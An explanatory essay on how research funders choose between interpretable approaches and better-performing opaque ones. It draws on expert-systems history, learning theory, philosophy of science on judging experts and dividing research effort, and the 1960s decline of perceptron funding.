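# How research managers choose between understood approaches and better-performing opaque ones

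## What the choice is and who makes it

Research managers decide which lines of research get money, staff or computing power. They include programme managers in government agencies, heads of laboratories, company boards and sometimes ministries. Many of them have to choose at some point between an approach that people understand and one that performs better but that nobody can fully explain. This choice comes up in many sciences, including artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1950s.

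Take a manager who is paying for software that tells doctors whether a patient has a dangerous infection. One team offers a program that applies rules written by specialists, and on test cases it is right 88 times in 100. Another team offers a neural network, a program that learned from examples. It is right 92 times in 100, and nobody on the team can explain its answers. Over a thousand patients the network would make 80 mistakes where the rules would make 120. Forty patients is a strong argument. But the forty depends on future patients resembling the test cases, and the manager has no way to look inside the network and see what happens if they don't. (People also dispute whether accuracy and clarity conflict as often as this example implies.)

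### Three meanings of "understood"

A manager who calls the rule-based program "understood" could mean that a person can follow each step from the input to the answer, that a theory explains why the method works and so predicts where it will fail, or that a mathematical proof limits how often the method errs. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained of similar vagueness in research papers, which kept calling models interpretable without defining the word. He distinguished models that a person can step through in reasonable time, models whose parts each have a plain meaning, and models whose training procedure has known properties. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts models by the same levels and still calls the concept ill-defined.

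A real system can be understood in one sense and not in another. Symbolic AI, which people build from explicit symbols and rules, has the best claim to readable steps. The National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999), a history of American funding for the field, describes symbolic AI's first famous program, the Logic Theorist of 1956. It proved theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* much as a trained logician would. Two of its makers, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, followed it with the General Problem Solver, which worked on a range of puzzles using fallible rules of thumb modelled on human ones.

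Expert systems are symbolic programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis. When the facts about a patient matched a rule's pattern, the program carried out that rule's action, and it could show the doctor its reasoning. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, reported that MYCIN scored better than practising physicians and as well as specialists when doctors used it as intended. He also reported that if a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, the program recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before then because the advice omitted treatment for the diarrhoea.

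Anyone could read the steps that led to that advice, but it was harder to know beforehand that the rules would not cover that case. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) explain in *Expert Systems* that MYCIN had no model of how diseases cause symptoms or how treatment cures them, and that the rules in systems of this type often include no statement of their limits.

Readable systems also become harder to read as they grow. The Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called R1 to work out which parts a computer order needed and how they fitted together. R1 had about 750 rules in 1979. By 1987, under the name XCON, it had 6,200, about half of which changed every year, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) described a program that was becoming harder to modify. Lipton even suggests that an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural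 network.

Statistical learning starts from examples instead of written rules, and its theory deals with how far a pattern in the examples will hold for new cases. For a program *f* and *n* training examples, the training error is

R_emp(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(X_i, Y_i, f(X_i)),

where X_i is an example, Y_i its correct label, and ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The true error R(f) is the average of the same quantity over all the cases that could turn up. Nobody can compute R(f), because nobody knows how all those cases are distributed, but mathematicians can often bound the gap between the two. As von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, make clear, the standard theory assumes that every example comes independently from one source and that the source does not change. They give drug discovery as a field where the assumption breaks down, since chemists pick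 by hand which compounds to test.

The support vector machine came out of this theory. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, described a program that places each example as a point in a space with very many dimensions and finds the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. Only the points nearest the boundary, the support vectors, fix its position. If the boundary separates the training examples without error, the expected error rate on a new case is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. With 30 support vectors and 1,000 examples, the ceiling is 3 percent, and Cortes and Vapnik report a ratio that low on a real problem, in a space of a billion dimensions. This bound applies to the average error rate and does not explain why a particular case lands on one side of the boundary.

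A support vector machine in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) shows how much that can matter. The program had learned to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94 percent of posts it had not seen in training. The researchers deleted random words from a single post, observed how the output changed, and fitted a simple model to the changes. They found that the program was relying on header words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. A guarantee like Cortes and Vapnik's would not have exposed the fault, because it covers only performance on cases from the same source as the training data. The unseen posts came from the same collection as the training posts, so the header words worked on them too.

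A neural network consists of many simple connected units, each of which combines its inputs according to numerical weights and passes the result on. Alspector and Dietterich (2020), in *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning*, use the example of reading handwritten characters. The input is a small black-and-white image, the output is a letter or numeral, and training adjusts the weights until the network's answers differ as little as possible from the correct labels. Deep learning uses networks with many layers of units. Researchers can record every weight at every moment of training, but Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that networks are hard to understand because so many quantities interact at once. They expect a theory to emerge, and they cite simple laws that already describe some overall measures of performance. They concede,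 however, that no unified framework explains why networks do so well, that engineers found most training methods by trial and error, and that the classical guarantees, which suit simple learners, do not account for how networks behave on new cases.

The manager with the 88 percent program therefore has readable steps, at least while the program stays small, but not necessarily a theory or a guarantee. Readable steps are useful because when the program makes a mistake, somebody can find the rule at fault and change it.

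### Four decisions that look like one

How much the two scores matter depends on what the manager is deciding. Starting a line of research, continuing it, scaling it up and putting its product to use are separate decisions, though managers can easily conflate them in a single budget meeting. McDermott's *The Formative Years* gives an unusually full account of how one company made these decisions about R1, which he built at Carnegie-Mellon University.

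In December 1978 he and a colleague proposed that Digital pay for a program to configure its orders. Herb Shanzer, the manager responsible, wanted to believe they could do it, but not enough to fund it, so they offered to build a small prototype first. Digital's own attempts with ordinary programming had failed, which was some reason to try another method, and a prototype was a cheap way to test one. A decision to start needs little more than a reason to try and a cheap test. A low score at this stage hardly counts against an approach, because so little work has gone into it.

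The prototype took one person about three months and had some 250 rules. About 60 people at Digital saw it configure simple orders in April 1979. None of them was sure it would ever manage complex ones, but the company decided to support more work. The target was that by the end of September the program would get at least 75 percent of orders right and be easy to correct when it got one wrong. McDermott met the target with a day and a half to spare, after tripling the number of rules. Progress towards a target that both sides agreed beforehand seems about the right standard for deciding whether to continue.

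Before using R1, Digital wanted a harder test. Six experts checked its output on the 50 most recent orders, spending eight hours on the first and about an hour on most of the others. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details finer than the company's human configurers dealt with, and concluded that one plant should begin using R1 and others should follow. McDermott and a Digital engineer repaired the faults after every ten orders, so the experts were not scoring the same program throughout. If each mistake fell in a different order, R1 got 38 of the 50 right, or 76 percent. It probably helped R1's case that people could trace each error to a rule or a parts description and then see it corrected. When managers decide whether to use a system, the kinds of error matter as much as the number, and so do who will catch them and whether future cases will resemble those in the test.

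Most of the scaling up came later. Bobrow and colleagues estimated the further investment at more than 50 person-years. Part of it went into extending the program from Digital's VAX computers to the PDP-11 family, which had more than ten times as many components. McDermott thought Digital would probably never have adopted R1 if he had begun with the PDP-11. A good result on a small version of a problem is thus weak evidence about the large version. Before scaling something up, a manager needs to know how size affects both its performance and its upkeep. XCON still performed satisfactorily as it grew, but it became harder to maintain.

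The gap between 88 and 92 is a poor reason for the manager with the infection software to stop funding either team. It becomes a reason to prefer one when doctors are about to rely on the software's answers, and by then she should also know which patients account for the gap.

### Who decides, and what they can judge

At DARPA, the American defence research agency that supplied most US funding for AI from the 1960s to the 1990s, the person closest to the choice is a programme manager who serves for three to five years. According to Cheney and Van Atta's *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*, this manager gathers ideas from researchers and the military, may fund small trial projects known as seedlings, and then has to persuade an office director and the agency's director. A list of questions that George Heilmeier drew up as director in the 1970s governs the approval. The questions cover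 what the applicant is trying to do, stated without jargon, how it is done today, what is new in the approach and why the applicant thinks it will succeed, as well as risk, cost, time and the "exams" that will check for success. A non-specialist can follow the answers, but an applicant can use either a theory or a test score to explain why an approach will succeed, and the list doesn't favour one over the other.

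Programme managers often know the field. Ken Perko, who sought out designs for DARPA's first stealth aircraft, had worked on drones that were hard to detect. Heilmeier, who was more senior, would approve the project only if the Air Force backed it, which is a judgement about customers more than about radar. A programme manager's knowledge also doesn't cover every rival method. In Alspector and Dietterich's article, Daphne Koller recalls that as a young researcher at Stanford she won funding for probabilistic methods within a DARPA programme that relied mostly on symbolic logic, after several conversations with its manager, Dave Gunning. The methods did well, but Gunning was hearing the case for them from the person who wanted the grant.

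Boards and committees can sometimes manage with less technical knowledge. Digital's steering committee for R1 had one member each from manufacturing, engineering and order processing, and its members could find out whether orders came out right without judging how the program worked. Funders of basic research have no such check. In 1955 the Rockefeller Foundation's Warren Weaver, a mathematician, and Robert Morison, its director for biological and medical research, doubted the proposal for the Dartmouth summer workshop that launched AI as a field. They gave it $7,500 anyway, a sum small enough to lose without much harm. When a British research council wanted an assessment of the whole field in 1973, it turned to Sir James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician who, as the National Research Council notes, had no expertise in AI. His sceptical survey, together with an American review that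 followed it, led DARPA to move money out of robotics. A ministry or council in that position has to choose an adviser before it can choose an approach, and it may be no better equipped to judge advisers than to judge approaches.

### What the histories leave out

Much of the evidence about such choices comes from case histories, which lean towards successes. Cheney and Van Atta studied nine DARPA programmes, favoured those that were easy to get information on, and relied on a single interview for most of them. They warn that the agency publicises its successes more than its failures, and several of their interviewees considered their own programme untypical. McDermott was describing his own program. The National Research Council admits that most histories of AI, including its own, draw on published papers and participants' memories and make little use of funders' files.

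Suppose an agency backs 100 opaque approaches and 10 succeed. If historians write up nine of the successes and nine of the 90 failures, half of the approaches in the histories will be successes, when the true figure is one in ten. Understood approaches would look better than they are if historians favored their successes in the same way. Case histories can show how people made a decision, including who asked for which test and what they overlooked, but readers can't work out a success rate from them.

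Bobrow and colleagues write that Digital almost cancelled R1 three times, because the term "expert system" had led people to expect an instant expert and the prototype kept making mistakes. Three earlier attempts to automate the same task had already failed, and if Digital had cancelled R1, it would probably have been recorded as a fourth failure.

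## How a non-specialist can judge between rival research approaches

A research manager who cannot follow a technical dispute can still find out a lot about the people in it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, worked out how much that would help her choose between them. He imagined a novice who hears two experts contradict each other, has no opinions on the subject that he trusts enough to settle the matter, and can't become an expert before he has to decide. Similarly, jurors didn't see the crime, but they can ask whether an eyewitness was really there and how good her eyesight is.

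The philosopher Goldman lists five things a novice might use to judge between experts in any field: their arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each of them, their credentials, their interests and their track records. A manager choosing between an understood approach and an opaque one may have the harder task of judging between two schools that each train their own students, referee their own papers and award their own degrees.

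### Five kinds of evidence

A novice can't check most of what experts say in an argument, but he can watch how well they answer each other's objections. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, Goldman treats this as inconclusive evidence that the first knows more. He gives much less weight to speed and polish, which a skilled debater can have without knowing much. Watching the exchange is less useful when the two schools disagree about what counts as an answer. The team that built the infection network may think its 92 percent fully answers the complaint that nobody can explain the program, while the people who wrote the rules will think it doesn't answer the complaint at all.

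Counting the experts on each side seems safer, and Goldman shows with some probability theory when it works. Let H be the claim that the network is the better investment, and suppose that experts X and Y both believe it. How far this should move the manager depends on

P(X and Y believe H | H) / P(X and Y believe H | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)],

where X and Y on the right stand for each expert's believing H. Say X would believe H 80 percent of the time if it were true and 40 percent of the time if it were false. The first bracket is then 2, and a manager who began with even odds should move to two to one. If Y is just as reliable and reached her view independently, the second bracket is also 2 and the odds become four to one. But if Y is a former student of X who repeats his opinion nine times in ten whether it is right or wrong, the second bracket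 is 0.9/0.9, or 1. Y adds nothing, and neither would fifty more students like her.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but he argues that agreement between people who aren't independent can still be worth something. He thinks Goldman's proof to the contrary depends on an illegitimate assumption. A student's agreement with her teacher might count, for instance, if she chose the teacher well. A manager rarely knows who is following whom, but she can at least ask each supporter whether he has tested the method himself or looked for faults that its inventors missed. In Goldman's account, these are the two ways a second opinion can count.

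He treats credentials as an indirect form of agreement. Examiners award a doctorate when a student has mastered the methods they consider fundamental and believes what they consider the basic facts of the field. If a field has two sets of examiners, a doctorate in neural networks mainly shows that people who believe in neural networks approve of the holder. The manager can use it to avoid incompetent people within a school of thought, but not to choose between schools.

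Interests are easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. He worries more about a bias shared by a whole research community, because every colleague the novice consults will have it too. Researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for money may come to habitually overstate their evidence to outsiders.

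A manager can assume that both rival schools want the grant, so their interests will seldom help in choosing between them. But a specialist's recommendation deserves more attention when it favors the rival school, because it goes against her own interest. Suppose a specialist in rule-based programs would recommend the network 30 percent of the time if it were better and only 5 percent of the time if it weren't. Her recommendation multiplies the odds that the network is better by six, whereas X's multiplied them by two.

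Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that a novice can check some of an expert's past answers without having the expertise himself, because a question that is beyond an outsider at one time can be easy later. Most people today can only guess whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things must know something, and the novice can tell this without learning what it is. A novice can judge a mechanic in the same way, by whether the repairs work.

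Of the five, track records are the most reliable for judging between rival schools, because neither school scores the results. But they favour claims that can be tested soon. A team that promises 92 percent accuracy on next month's patients will have its result in a month. A critic who says the network will go wrong when the hospital changes its laboratory equipment may wait years for a test, and if the hospital never changes it, she will get no credit.

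A manager can partly correct for this by asking the critics for predictions she can check soon, such as which kinds of patient the network will get wrong in the next test. If they have a theory that explains when methods fail, they should be able to make such predictions. If they can't, they may understand their own approach less well than they think.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for abandoning Goldman's problem of how a novice can decide which expert to believe. A research manager still has to fund something, but she can choose an approach to fund without believing either expert.

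### Pursuit and acceptance

Accepting an idea means treating it as established, while pursuing it means putting work into it, which may be sensible long before anybody should accept it. The philosopher Larry Laudan drew this distinction in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) and applied it to research traditions, which are large, long-lived families of theories and methods. According to Von Eckardt's *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (1990), Laudan holds that it is rational to pursue a tradition if it has a higher rate of progress than any of its rivals. The rate of progress is how the tradition's success at solving problems changes over time.

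Suppose the rule-writers' program has improved from 86 to 88 percent in five years, while the network has improved from 70 to 85. A doctor and a research manager can agree on this evidence and still have reason to choose differently. The doctor needs a program today, and the rules still score higher, but the manager is deciding what to fund for the next five years, and the network is improving faster.

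Von Eckardt criticised the rule, using the dispute over whether cognitive science was worth pursuing as her main case. One difficulty is that a new tradition has no rate of progress yet. Another is that fast progress can stop, so the network might stay at 85 for a decade. As she states it, though, the rule gives one sufficient reason for pursuit, so a manager can have other reasons and would need some way of weighing them together.

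### What an idea is worth before anyone knows if it works

Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, propose a simple sum. Work on an idea can end in three ways: people accept it, reject it or remain undecided. Each ending has a value for knowledge and a cost in money, time and effort, and each has some probability if the work goes ahead. The worth of pursuing the idea is

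worth = expected epistemic value − expected practical cost,

where

expected epistemic value = V(accept) × P(accept) + V(reject) × P(reject) + V(undecided) × P(undecided),

and the expected cost has the same form, with costs in place of the values. Rejection can be worth something too, because ruling out a tempting idea saves other people the trouble.

Understanding affects the choice through the value researchers place on each idea. If they want to know why something happens, an idea that would explain it is worth more to them than one that would only predict it. If they just need predictions, it may not be. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues leave those values to the people making the choice and don't take sides on whether deep learning can provide understanding. Understanding could also change the other terms in the comparison. When people can follow how a method works, they may find its faults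 with less effort, and a failure is more likely to end in a clear rejection than in an inconclusive result.

Curtis-Trudel and colleagues' main example is AlphaFold, a deep-learning program from DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. Finding a single shape by experiment can take weeks or months, while AlphaFold takes seconds. A public database now holds more than 214 million of its predictions. Many ideas in biology became worth pursuing because AlphaFold made them easier to pursue. Some structural biologists have nevertheless called for continued work on how proteins fold, which the predictions don't explain. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues warn that easy results now could leave the field short of theory later, when it may be hard to catch up. They also warn that developers of language models put a lot of effort into raising benchmark scores even where nobody is sure that a higher score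 reflects the ability it is meant to measure.

The sum leaves out ethical considerations, as they acknowledge, so it doesn't count the harm from rare failures in use. They also designed it for single hypotheses and models. A research manager who applies it to a whole approach is stretching it, but probably reasonably, since pursuing an approach involves pursuing many particular ideas.

A more basic objection is that nobody has these numbers, or a common unit for knowledge and money. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues answer that deciding takes informed judgement in practice, and that they aren't describing how scientists do it. The sum separates the different reasons for pursuit, and a manager can use it to see which of her guesses matter most.

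### A trial before the commitment

Suppose a manager has 4 units of money. A is an understood approach with a 60 percent chance of yielding 10, and it costs 3. B is an opaque approach with a 20 percent chance of yielding 50, and it costs 4. To keep things simple, failure yields nothing. Then

A: 0.6 × 10 − 3 = 3

B: 0.2 × 50 − 4 = 6.

B is worth twice as much as A, although it will probably fail. If she values understanding for its own sake, she can add that value to A's yield of 10, but she would have to add 5 for A to match B. B's advantage is less certain than it looks, however, because the estimated 20 percent chance of success probably came from B's supporters. If the true chance is 14 percent, B is worth 3, the same as A.

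Now suppose that 1 of B's 4 units buys a trial that shows for certain whether B will work. If B passes, she spends the other 3 on finishing it. If it fails, she spends them on A. The plan is worth

0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × (0.6 × 10) − 4 = 10 + 4.8 − 4 = 10.8.

She spends 4 either way, and the extra 4.8 comes from being able to try A in the four cases in five where B would have failed. The trial also makes her less dependent on B's supporters, because she no longer needs to know whether B's chance of working is 20 percent or 14. If that chance is *p*, the plan is worth 2 + 44*p*, which beats putting the money straight into A whenever *p* is above about 2.3 percent.

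Few trials are decisive. Let *s* be the chance that B passes if it would really work, and *f* the chance that it passes if it wouldn't. If the manager follows the result, the plan is worth

2 + 8.8*s* − 4.8*f*.

If *s* is 80 percent and *f* is 20 percent, the plan is worth 8.08, still well above 6, even though a pass now means only that B has an even chance of working. If *s* drops to 50 percent and *f* stays at 20 percent, the plan is worth 5.44, and she would have done better to fund B outright. B would still have about a 13.5 percent chance of working after failing such a poor trial, so finishing B would be worth about 3.8, against 3 for switching to A. She should therefore continue with B whatever the result, so there is no reason to hold the trial.

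In this example, wrongly failing a good approach does nearly twice as much damage as wrongly passing a bad one. A rise of ten percentage points in the rate of the first error means a loss of 0.88, compared with 0.48 for the second. This is a reason to make an early test of an opaque method fairly lenient. The balance would change if B's potential yield were smaller, or if a wrong pass led to something worse than wasted money, such as doctors using the program. DARPA's seedlings are trials of roughly this kind, and so was the prototype of R1.

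### Paying for both

Trying the approaches one at a time suits a manager with a small budget. A large agency, or several funders together, can pay for both at once. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) argues that a scientific community should often pursue both approaches at once, even when everybody agrees which is better.

Kitcher imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models out of something like toy parts. Everyone agrees that a chemist has a better chance with the photographs, so they all use photographs, and they are still working on the problem. Each chose sensibly, but the community would have had a better chance if some of them had built models. Kitcher also gives the real example of continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s geophysicists had what looked like rigorous proofs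 that continents couldn't move, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, went on developing the theory that they did. Kitcher thinks it was better for geology that a few people persisted, even if the evidence at the time was against them.

This is partly about the difference between pursuing a theory and accepting it, but Kitcher doesn't think that distinction is enough to explain why a researcher would work on the weaker theory. A lone researcher who wanted the truth would presumably work on the theory most likely to be true. Working on the weaker one starts to make sense when she knows that many others are already working on the stronger one.

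To show when splitting pays, he supposes that *n* people working on approach *i* have a chance of success of

p_i(n) = p_i(1 − e^(−kn)).

Here p_i is the ceiling, the chance of success with unlimited staff, and *k* measures how quickly extra people bring the approach up to it. If only one approach can work and there are *N* people in all, the best number to put on the stronger approach is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k,

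provided this is less than *N*. Take 20 people, ceilings of 60 and 20 percent, and *k* = 0.2. With everyone on the stronger approach, the chance of an answer is about 59 percent. With 13 on the stronger and 7 on the weaker it is about 71 percent. A twenty-first person would add only about 0.2 percentage points to the stronger approach if all 20 others were already on it, and about 3.6 points if she went alone to the weaker one. By this reasoning a manager should find out what other funders are supporting before she decides, because a grant to the approach she likes less may do more good.

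Splitting the workforce isn't always best. If *k* is 0.05, so that each person makes much less difference, all 20 should work on the stronger approach. Kitcher also considers approaches that achieve very little until enough people have joined. When one of these needs the whole workforce to reach its ceiling, he again finds that everyone should work on the stronger one.

Scientists may spread out across rival approaches without anyone directing them. In Kitcher's model, people who want a prize will leave a crowded approach for a less promising one to share the credit with fewer rivals. But if the weaker approach needs several people to make progress, nobody gains by moving alone, and the whole community can get stuck on the stronger one. Kitcher's remedy is the head of a laboratory, who can move a group of people together. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*,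 similarly argues that a good division depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as on individual self-interest. A funder could have the same effect as a laboratory head by setting aside money for the less popular approach.

Kitcher himself raises the objection that scientists don't know these probabilities. He replies that philosophers make the same simplification whenever they assign numbers to how well the evidence supports a theory, and that scientists do have a rough sense of when too many people are working on something. A rough sense can tell a manager that an approach has too few people, but not whether it should have seven or four. Kitcher also assumes in his model that everyone will recognise a correct answer, but rival schools may not. If a network predicts infections well, its builders might consider it a success while people who wanted to know what causes infections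 consider the job unfinished.

### Asking people from neighbouring fields

All these sums need estimates, which funders usually get from panels of specialists. In *Criteria for Scientific Choice*, Weinberg (1963), then director of the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, argued that such panels had a serious weakness. A panel of oceanographers will always find that oceanography needs more money, he wrote, because "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant are usually one and the same." He didn't think journals solved the problem either, since referees check whether a paper follows the rules of its field but not whether those rules are any good.

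Specialists can answer what Weinberg called internal questions, which are whether the field is ready for progress and whether the people in it are competent. He thought external questions, which concern technological, social and scientific merit, mattered more. He proposed judging a field's scientific merit by how much it contributes to the fields around it. Researchers in those neighbouring fields are better placed to judge that contribution, so he wanted low-energy physicists on panels that judged high-energy physics, people from nuclear energy on panels that judged low-energy physics, and people from conventional energy on panels that judged nuclear energy.

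Weinberg was comparing whole fields, but his proposal also applies to rival approaches. For the infection software, the manager could add a statistician, a hospital microbiologist and a doctor from another hospital to a panel of AI specialists. These members, who needn't belong to either school, could judge whether the test cases look like real patients and whether either program would teach people outside AI anything. They may not be impartial, because neighbouring fields often compete for the same money. Weinberg himself gave high marks to nuclear energy, his own field, and admitted that he was biased.

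Weinberg gave high-energy physics poor marks because he thought its discoveries had little bearing on the rest of science and it used up brilliant people. Victor Weisskopf, then head of CERN, the European physics laboratory, objected in their exchange, published as *Two Open Letters* (1964). Protons and neutrons make up all matter, Weisskopf wrote, so research into their structure could hardly be remote from other sciences. Weinberg replied that the question was how fast to push the field compared with others. Before quantum mechanics, the lack of a theory of the atom had held up all of physical science, and he saw few fields that similarly needed results from high-energy physics to advance.

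Weinberg thought the main problem with his criteria was that people often recognise one science's bearing on another only long after the original discovery. When physicists discovered nuclear magnetic resonance, nobody could have guessed that chemists would use it to work out the structure of molecules. An opaque method with no obvious use outside its own field could also prove useful in another field later.

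His answer was to apply the external criteria only to expensive science. He was happy for society to support work that met none of them, provided the researchers were good, the subject was ready and the work stayed fairly small. A manager could treat a cheap trial of an unfamiliar method the same way, and consult researchers in neighbouring fields when its supporters ask for the rest of the budget.

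## Why neural networks lost their funding in the 1960s

In the late 1950s the US Navy's research office paid for a fairly cheap trial of an unfamiliar method, the perceptron, a neural network that learned to sort simple images from examples. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, was building it. By the mid-1960s he couldn't get the money for a much larger one, and the two other main American groups working on neural networks were moving to other work. Most of the damage came before *Perceptrons*, the 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that is popularly believed to have ended the field by proving that such machines couldn't work. The book's proof covered only the simplest kind of network.

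*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) reconstructs the dispute from publications and interviews with people on both sides, including two former officials of the Navy office. One of them, Marshall Yovits, had joined Rosenblatt in presenting the perceptron to the press in July 1958. A simulated version correctly classified squares on a screen as left or right 97 times in 100. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. Researchers in symbolic AI thought Rosenblatt was a showman, but they made large promises too. In 1960 Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to take over every human function in organisations in much less than 25 years, according to *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* in *Communications of the ACM*.

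### What a perceptron computes

Rosenblatt's first machine, the Mark 1, had 400 light sensors that served as its retina. Fixed and mostly random wires ran from the sensors to 512 association units, each of which switched on when the signals reaching it passed a threshold. These units fed eight response units, which gave the answer. Training changed only the last set of connections, so people call the machine a single-layer perceptron. A response unit computes

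output = 1 if w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise,

where each v is 1 if an association unit is on and 0 if it is off, each w is the weight of that unit's connection, and θ is the response unit's threshold.

If the unit's answer is right, the training rule doesn't change the weights. If the unit gives 0 instead of 1, the rule adds a small amount to the weight of every active connection, and if it gives 1 instead of 0, the rule subtracts the same amount. Rosenblatt showed in 1960 that this always leads to a correct set of weights in a finite number of steps, if one exists. Minsky later said that he hadn't believed this at first and admired Rosenblatt for guessing it.

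For some tasks no correct set exists. The standard example is "exclusive or", or XOR, where the answer should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. If the two inputs feed a response unit directly, the weights have to meet four conditions:

- both inputs off: 0 < θ
- only input 1 on: w₁ ≥ θ
- only input 2 on: w₂ ≥ θ
- both inputs on: w₁ + w₂ < θ

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, w₁ + w₂ must be larger than θ, which contradicts the last condition. Training therefore cannot find weights that satisfy all the conditions.

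Adding one "hidden" unit between the inputs and the response unit solves the problem. In one such network, each input connects to the response unit with a weight of 1, and the response unit has a threshold of 0.5. The hidden unit switches on only when both inputs are on, and its connection to the response unit has a weight of −2. One input alone produces a total of 1, which is above the threshold, so the answer is 1, while both inputs together produce 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, which is below it, so the answer is 0. Researchers knew by 1961 that hidden units could do this. They could choose the weights by hand for a small case, but they had no reliable way to train a network with more than one layer of adjustable connections.

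### What the 1969 book proved

The Mark 1 already had fixed units between its retina and its response units, so it could have computed XOR for two particular points if one association unit was connected to both. Minsky and Papert asked more generally how much of the retina a single association unit would need as input. They thought the perceptron was interesting as a way of computing only if each unit took input from a small part of the retina.

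Minsky and Papert studied parity, the task of determining whether the number of lit points is odd or even (XOR, when there are two points). They proved that computing it requires at least one association unit connected to every point on the retina. An association unit in the Mark 1 could have at most 40 connections to its 400 sensors, so the machine could not have computed parity over the whole retina, whatever its weights. They also studied connectedness, the task of determining whether a figure is in one piece. On a retina of 100 by 100 points, this would require some units to be connected to many hundreds of points each. An ordinary computer program can easily do both tasks one step at a time.

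David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that people can't do these things at a glance either. Nobody can see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, and Rosenblatt was trying to imitate human perception. This is a reasonable answer about parity, but the perceptron also had more ordinary weaknesses, which Rosenblatt himself had described in 1962. If it was trained only on squares on the left of its retina, it couldn't recognise one on the right. It also had trouble separating a figure from its background.

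Minsky and Papert proved nothing comparable about networks with several adjustable layers. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", said it was important to find out whether they were right, and acknowledged that somebody might discover a powerful learning theorem. Block thought the possibilities of these larger networks were mostly unexplored. A careful non-specialist who read both sides could have seen that the theorem covered only one layer and that the two sides disagreed about the rest.

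### Who was paying

Symbolic AI had a much richer funder in ARPA (now DARPA), which opened an office for computing research in 1962. Olazaran cites an estimate from the historian James Fleck that ARPA supplied about 75 percent of American AI funding for ten years from 1964. ARPA concentrated the money on a few centres where symbolic AI was dominant, chiefly MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University. According to the National Research Council, a computing programme at MIT called Project MAC spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year, or roughly $770,000, on AI, with few specific objectives.

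Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research from the mid-1950s to the early 1980s, told Olazaran that his office had funds "at the level of" $40,000 or $50,000 in the 1960s, while ARPA could provide hundreds of thousands or millions. If he meant yearly grants, the AI work in Project MAC alone received as much money as 15 to 19 such grants combined. Denicoff said the Navy never gave Rosenblatt the money he needed, and that Rosenblatt failed to get it from ARPA or the National Science Foundation because he wasn't offering a large practical benefit.

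Richard O'Brien, who headed Rosenblatt's division at Cornell University, remembered the sums differently. At a tribute after Rosenblatt's death in 1971, O'Brien said that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in grants only a few years before. He may have been counting all of Rosenblatt's projects, which by then included experiments on memory in rats. Neither man was quoting from accounts. Yovits, who had been responsible for Rosenblatt's early Navy funding, agreed with Denicoff that the office rarely supported big projects. The gap between Navy and ARPA funding was therefore probably real, though nobody can say exactly how large it was for Rosenblatt.

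### Checking the explanations against the dates

Researchers began leaving neural networks before the proof was published in 1969, which suggests that it did not cause the collapse. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University spent the early 1960s trying to train networks with more than one adjustable layer. Widrow said they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded", and around 1965 they turned to adaptive antennas, where their learning rule worked well. At the nearby Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a group funded by the Army since 1960 ran out of money for neural networks in about 1966 and began work on Shakey, a mobile robot controlled by symbolic programs. Denicoff said he knew "for a fact" that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book containing the proof appeared.

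However, the criticism was much older than the proof. Minsky and Rosenblatt had been arguing at conferences since the late 1950s, and Minsky published some of his main objections in 1961. Neural network researchers told Olazaran that these arguments had an important effect by the mid-1960s. Expert opinion could therefore have influenced funders at the right time, but in 1964 it would have been the opinion of a rival who was still working on theorems that took him and Papert years to finish.

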